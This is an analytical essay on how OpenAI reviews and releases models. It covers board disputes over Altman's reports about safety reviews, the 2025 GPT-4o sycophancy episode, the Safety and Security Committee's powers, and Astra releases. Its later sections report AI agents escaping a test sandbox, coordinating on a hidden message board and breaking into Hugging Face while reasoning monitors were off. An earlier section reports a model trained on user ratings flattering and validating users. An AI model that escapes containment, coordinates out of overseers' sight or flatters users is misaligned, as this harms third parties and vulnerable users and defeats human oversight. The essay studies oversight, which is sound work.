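Two other disputes about the safety board concerned what Altman told his colleagues about reviews. Unlike the India test, neither involved Microsoft's conduct.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner asked for the documents and found that the most controversial features had not been approved, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which cites the New Yorker's reporting. Only one of the three had been approved. This account comes from journalists who interviewed insiders, so it is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, but the documents Toner requested should be able to settle it.

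The later dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's answer supports the accusation that Altman gave her a false reason for skipping the review, but it does not establish that the model went out unreviewed, or that the rules required a review of an update to a model the safety board had already seen.

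Murati knew of the problem first, and the directors probably learned of it from her in the autumn of 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had called Toner and suggested she talk to Murati, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which also draws on Hagey's reporting.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that directors cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and misleading others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Molo's version of events was true, but his reasoning matches Campbell's.

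"I was not trying to deceive the Board," Altman testified, and he said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU. A misunderstanding is possible, especially if the rules on updates were vague, but it is a less convincing explanation for several separate incidents than for one.

In both disputes, someone found the discrepancy by checking sources other than Altman. The directors would have depended less on luck if the safety board had sent its verdicts directly to them. Instead, they heard about the reviews from Altman, whose decisions they were supposed to oversee.

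### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The directors had a strong legal position. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and a charity has no owners who can vote its directors out. Schizer told the jury that a charity's board oversees the organization's managers rather than managing it directly, and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. McCauley testified that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors".

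The directors' distrust had built up slowly. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2023 the directors also learned that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified.

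On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him, according to the blog history *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire all of them. If they had all accepted, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with 25 employees, and the other 745 would have worked for Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them. Microsoft also pressed the directors to reverse their decision, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

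The directors handled the dismissal badly, partly because of a promise of confidentiality, or something close to one. They felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence, according to the passage from Hagey's book in *More details of when Sam Altman was fired by the OpenAI board* (2025). They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive, but she joined the revolt. The directors gave employees only one vague sentence of explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

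Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Kokotajlo's shares, for example, were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Greed alone does not fairly explain the letter, since people may reasonably object when directors remove a popular leader and will not say why. But the signers had an interest in the company's growth, and the public the charity was supposed to serve had no part in the decision to sign.

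Nine advisers at Axon got a project paused by resigning, although they had no legal power to stop it. OpenAI's directors had full legal power but gave way when staff threatened to resign. In both cases, the side that prevailed lacked formal authority over the decision but could impose consequences that management or the directors were unwilling to accept.

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Altman used nearly the same words in court, conceding "a breakdown of trust between me and the board". So it is wrong to describe the November 2023 dismissal as an attempt to stop a dangerous model.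 The episode is still relevant to safety because some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety reviews, and directors who cannot rely on such statements cannot tell whether the reviews are working.

Dismissing the chief executive was also far too drastic for the problem. When Toner found that two features lacked approval, a useful response would have been to hold those features. For GPT-4 Turbo, the board could have ordered a review and waited for the result. The directors could presumably have given such instructions, but OpenAI had no established procedure for this, and they depended on the chief executive to carry them out. Dismissal was their one strong power, but it threatened everyone's job and shares at once and was hard to use a second time. The directors might have won if they had prepared a successor and a full public explanation. But a board will seldom enforce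 a two-week hold if it must carefully plan the chief executive's removal to do so.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. A month later, it published a plan under which executives would make release decisions and the board could reverse them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In 2024, it created the Safety and Security Committee. Campbell was less reassured by the new directors, who she thought lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had.

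### What the 2026 verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. Musk had alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that Microsoft had aided the breach.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and it had never set out to judge the company's safety record. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge had told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The verdict also left undecided whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors. OpenAI's witnesses did not settle that question either. Zico Kolter, a director, said that in his experience the company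 had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after these events. Musk said he would appeal, though a ruling on the deadline alone would not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo should have gone to the safety board.

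## GPT-4o in 2025: releases decided by user reaction

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from May 2024 to August 2025. Twice in 2025, users' reactions determined what OpenAI did with it. In April, OpenAI released an update because trial users liked it, although some of the company's expert testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested.

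### The April update

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. For the April update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept the model from flattering people. The new version was sycophantic, and besides praising users it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

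OpenAI had tested the update offline, running it on prepared questions in subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

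Accounts of what the expert testers said differ. OpenAI wrote that some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the complaint stayed on Slack and never reached the formal test results, which would then have lacked the most important finding.

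In A/B tests, however, users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the reporters. OpenAI launched it, and later called this "the wrong call". The expert testers were in effect advisory reviewers, and OpenAI overrode them. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was following automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. Delaying the launch would have done little harm, since users already had a working model and OpenAI could have spent a few weeks building a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had built one in 2022.

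The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

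The expert testers had judged the update more accurately than the A/B participants. The users who complained also recognized the problem, and did so within a weekend. The A/B participants may have missed it because each saw only a few responses in private, and it is hard to mark down a response that has just flattered you. People complaining in public could read each other's conversations and notice that the chatbot was praising everybody. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

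A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and 55% prefer it. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the preference is almost certainly real. But if they prefer it because it praises them, they all share the same error, and Condorcet's theorem doesn't hold for shared errors. The average also hides rare harm. After August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of a sample of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A test of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and some of them might give the flattering version a thumbs-up.

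A rise in daily use does not show that an update is good for users either. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but even then, more use would not mean that they were better off.

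OpenAI's rollback was also incomplete, because it kept recent gains in maths, science and coding by returning to a late-March version that Altman counted among the overly sycophantic ones. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April, had sued in August. The claim that ChatGPT caused these deaths is an allegation, and the Times's cases can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so a gate that stopped only the April update would not have prevented those conversations.

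After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its reviews and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can partly check that last promise. For example, OpenAI announced a small change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in its release notes for 22 January 2026. The blocking rule is harder to check because OpenAI did not say who could invoke it. The managers who discounted the testers' doubts in April could presumably do so again.

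### The August withdrawal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, with no notice period. Willison (2025) explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company wanted to remove a confusing menu of models, which had left many people using an old default. Around noon the next day, California time, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he said it was back for all paying users. He said he would watch usage to decide how long to keep it and promised "plenty of notice" before any removal.

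OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. Some early complaints may have come from a fault in the software that chose a model for each question. It broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", Altman wrote in a post that Willison reproduced. But many protesters missed GPT-4o's manner, not its intelligence, and Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued such traits, TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reported.

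*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August that used the protest hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). However, the posts came from only 381 accounts.

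For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it identifies demands. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about nine for every million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time.

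The protesters nevertheless raised a problem that OpenAI's experts had missed. The company had treated GPT-5 as a replacement because it performed better on most tasks, but some people had built working habits around one model or relied on it for comfort, so removing it suddenly harmed them. A reviewer who asked how these people would be affected on 8 August could have recommended a notice period without judging which model was better. Release gates usually cover what a company adds, and this case is a good argument for reviewing removals too.

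Users were much less qualified to judge whether GPT-4o was safe for them, because they could find it comforting and still be wrong about whether it was helping. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, yet Altman agreed within about a day of the launch to restore it. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

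In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This let people keep GPT-4o for most purposes while other models handled the riskier conversations, but many protesters objected to this too. Commercial pressure continued. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

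On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now had the improvements in personality and creative work that people had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in customized chatbots until 3 April.

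ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the 0.1% could still represent several hundred thousand people. If OpenAI counted all users, the figure also understates demand, because GPT-4o had come back only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Still, the figure is better evidence of how many people wanted the model than a count of posts. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It gave users fifteen days' notice, which was better than none but hardly "plenty".

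### People who are harmed but never use the model

Both episodes mainly concerned a model's effects on its own users, but many of the dangers that lead people to propose release gates fall on others. A man who loses his savings to a fraud written with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot himself. An A/B test would include the fraudster, who would probably rate the model highly, but not the victim. A company that releases whatever its users prefer therefore overlooks some of the people its models could harm most.

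People who never use a model can also benefit from it, for instance when a hospital uses it to find security flaws before criminals do, but they have no reason to post about a release they have never heard of. Users who love a product are easy to find and highly motivated, like the patients who campaign for a drug before a US advisory committee. A panel or a carefully chosen sample of the public has to speak for people who don't use the model.

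### Consulting a sample of the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the second approach in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed principles for a chatbot's behaviour and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The organizers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

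The organizers did not simply keep the most popular statements. They sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to qualify. One that 86% of both groups agreed with scored 0.74 and passed, while one that 99% of one group and 60% of the other agreed with scored 0.59 and failed, however large the first group was. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported. A minority too small to form its own group could not block statements this way.

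Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The lists shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well on language and maths. However, the organizers had excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, so the sample probably under-represented those who would never use a chatbot.

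OpenAI has asked the public whether the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, matched what people wanted. *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025, reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the rules, and changed some rules where they did not. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

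Neither consultation asked participants to make a release decision. Huang and colleagues built their two models for a research comparison, and OpenAI asked people how its models should behave but kept control over which models to offer and when. A self-selected group of users, by contrast, got OpenAI to reverse its removal of GPT-4o in about a day. A company could give a representative sample comparable influence by asking it, before the next retirement, how much notice users should get, and committing to the answer.

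## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the staff Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) share the decision to release a model. The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and it can overrule the chief executive.

### From test results to a decision

The procedure comes from the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody would have expected harm on that scale from the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. In the same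 revision, OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of the framework and left them to its other rules.

Suppose OpenAI wants to offer customers a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals. They have decided beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. They then send SAG a capabilities report with the results.

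SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs closer study, such as tests by outside experts. If the model has reached High, staff also write a safeguards report that lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The two reports are the main documents in the evidence file.

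SAG then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes better ones or a narrower release. It may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. Under a marginal-risk clause, it also considers what rivals have already released. It must try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. SAG is therefore advisory. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, because SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", that is, to block a decision by prolonging debate.

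The rule against filibusters is reasonable because it prevents SAG from gaining a veto by never finishing its review, but it also lets the chief executive decide before SAG has given any advice. The framework sets no minimum time for a review. OpenAI could have given SAG a fixed number of days and let leadership act alone only after they had passed.

If the chief executive overrode SAG, employees could find out, because OpenAI promises to document SAG's reasoning and give staff a summary of its recommendation on request. The public might not find out, because for major launches OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for the decision, but not SAG's recommendation.

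After the chief executive makes a decision, the SSC can review it and demand reports, and the board can reverse it or require a different course of action. A reversal could come after customers have the model.

The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after SAG reviews them. If he found a threshold inconvenient, he could change it instead of overriding SAG.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update this version, but the version was still in force in early September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. In May 2026 the company had added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document refers readers to the 2025 procedure for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

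In November OpenAI described further changes, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It wrote that its determinations at each stage of development and deployment "may be reviewed" with SAG. That is weaker than the 2025 text, which requires SAG to review every deployment the framework covers. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post, but OpenAI should make clear whether the review is optional.

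### How the committee gained its powers

The SSC was much weaker at first. OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, six months after Altman's return as chief executive. Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to advise the directors on how to supervise him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

Altman left the committee that September. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie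 die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and had the power to object, agreed not to in return for a list of commitments.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the SSC would keep its existing power to order safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can use this power even when a model's risk is low enough for release under the company's own thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power in almost the same words.

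Under the agreements, the SSC can stop a model that has passed every test. This is their most important provision, because the chief executive can change the thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them would be no stricter than he wanted. The SSC could, for example, hold back a chatbot that is useless to terrorists but encourages delusions in vulnerable users. Kolter appears to read his job that broadly. He told the Associated Press in a November 2025 interview that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

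The California agreement also promises the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which a contract between the Foundation and the company will set out. A right to approve is stronger than a right to reverse, because the company must get approval before it acts. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "safety and security". The memorandum adds that the right will be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but outsiders know very little about that practice.

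On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair cannot be one of those directors, but he can attend all their meetings and receives the information they regularly get. This access is an improvement on the period before Altman's dismissal, when the directors relied on Altman to tell them about safety reviews.

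Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The agreements also made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum.

### Two formal delays

In the 2025 interview, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered under oath in May 2026, at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

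This testimony is the best available evidence that the SSC has changed what OpenAI does. It is specific and sworn, and the committee's records could disprove it if it were false. The informal delays are also plausible, since a good reviewer often notices missing information before finding a reason to block a release.

However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, what worried its members or what the company changed. His word "requested" leaves it unclear whether the company could have refused. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management was happy to accept.

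The rate of delays is also uncertain. David Robinson, a safety lead who has since left OpenAI, oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If the SSC had reviewed about that many models, two formal delays would be a substantial share. Outsiders would learn far more than they can from the total if OpenAI published a short notice after each delayed release with the original date, the concern and the change. OpenAI could leave out anything useful to an attacker.

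OpenAI could publish this in its annual report on progress towards its mission, which the California agreement requires it to make fully public. It had not published a first report by early September 2026 and does not appear to have done so since, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, how it heard about safety incidents and what resources it had. OpenAI could omit all of that and still comply, because the agreement requires only evidence of progress.

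### Part-time members and overlapping boards

The September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain is the most detailed critique of the committee. Its five authors were not neutral, since they work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which both opposed the restructuring. The report calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". But they rated OpenAI as compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony, and that makes their other findings easier to trust.

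One criticism of the committee is that it may be too weak to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and no public evidence has been found that the OpenAI Foundation employs anybody to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

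Like the SSC's members, the directors on a large company's audit committee are part-time, but an outside accounting firm checks the books for them. Without a similar outside check, the SSC has to rely on files that OpenAI's own staff prepare.

The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

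In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and Kolter was the only exception. The nine included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, so three of the SSC's four members served on both boards, assuming its membership had not changed since 2025. The critics also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. Directors who serve on both boards have to ignore revenue when they vote on safety, but they will have seen the revenue figures as company directors.

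The criticism that the *Frontier Governance Framework* is a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework is less convincing. The newer document does lack some of the older one's promises, such as halting development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist. But it applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths, and it includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI also wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework, especially where its practices go beyond the law. The criticism is stronger on enforcement, because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework but not for breaking promises that appear only in the older one.

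On 9 September, OpenAI addressed part of the complaint about overlapping boards by adding Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and has advised the US government on AI. Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work.

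Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both the Foundation's board and the company's. But Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts him as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October. The review calls the appointment "the bare minimum", since nine of the now eleven directors still serve on both boards.

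Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. Within a day of joining, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. But if the four earlier members all stayed, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority vote, he and Kolter would need a vote from at least one of those three to block a release.

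### The Hugging Face incident

Roughly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. A release gate could not have prevented this by refusing a release, because it happened during testing.

Staff had several chances to stop the tests. As Not For Private Gain recounts, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring a model's reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

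Staff apparently made the key decisions. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or its Safety and Security Committee knew about the warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is sensible but comes after the damage.

The incident falls into a gap between OpenAI's rules. Most steps of the Preparedness Framework begin when somebody wants to deploy a model, so they don't apply to a test. OpenAI could have chosen an earlier checkpoint for review if it expected a severe risk during development. The SSC has broader authority, since the 2025 agreements cover safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and it could have set rules for when staff must stop a test. But members who see a finished evidence file will not hear about a decision that responders made on 27 June unless someone has a duty to tell them. Requiring staff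 to report every escape from a test environment to Kolter within a day would take almost no effort.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general and one of the officials who had approved OpenAI's restructuring, sued the company and the Foundation over the incident on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. No court has yet tested these claims.

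OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that OpenAI had also promised in September to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The significance of the warning signs in June was uncertain, so the same standard would be useful for reports to the SSC.

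On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

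These assessors can look for problems months before anyone writes a safeguards report. They could do for the SSC what an accounting firm does for an audit committee, especially if they reported their findings directly to SSC members. But Goodfire, at least, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Robinson thinks the problem is broader than any one review. In a letter in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. The SSC could be one of those layers, but the decisions in June and July show how much can go wrong before a model reaches the committee.

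### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next major decision was to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, despite rating its cyber capabilities Critical. It limited the strongest cyber functions to selected testers.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI never made the update and was improvising its safeguards for Astra.

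OpenAI could reply that it followed the purpose of the rule. It paused some of its work on Astra in August and kept its largest training run on hold until August 28. It also described specific protections, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption and limits on the tools the model could use. Still, people who write a safety standard after seeing a model they hope to release will be tempted to write one that the model meets. The SSC could have insisted on an updated framework before the release, but it is unclear whether it considered doing so.

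Under OpenAI's rules, SAG should have made a recommendation on Astra, and Altman or his delegate should have made the decision, subject to the SSC's right to approve it. It is unclear who first proposed restricting the cyber functions, or whether SAG or the SSC asked for a longer delay.

A release review may also come too late to change some decisions easily. Before the launch, there were rumours that OpenAI had used a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumours were true, engineers had made an important safety decision during training. By the time of the release review, reversing it might have meant retraining much of the model.

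OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and explained in November that it does this "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It is unclear who made the decision. Staff may have concluded that they could not write a convincing safeguards report. SAG may have recommended against release and persuaded Altman, the chief executive, or he may have decided by himself. The SSC may also have stopped a release that management wanted, which would be by far the strongest evidence that its power is real.

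In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The claim is plausible, because Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier. The pause suggests that management will accept an expensive delay, at least in the months after a public disaster. Neither the pause nor the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra shows what would happen if the SSC wanted a delay and management did not.

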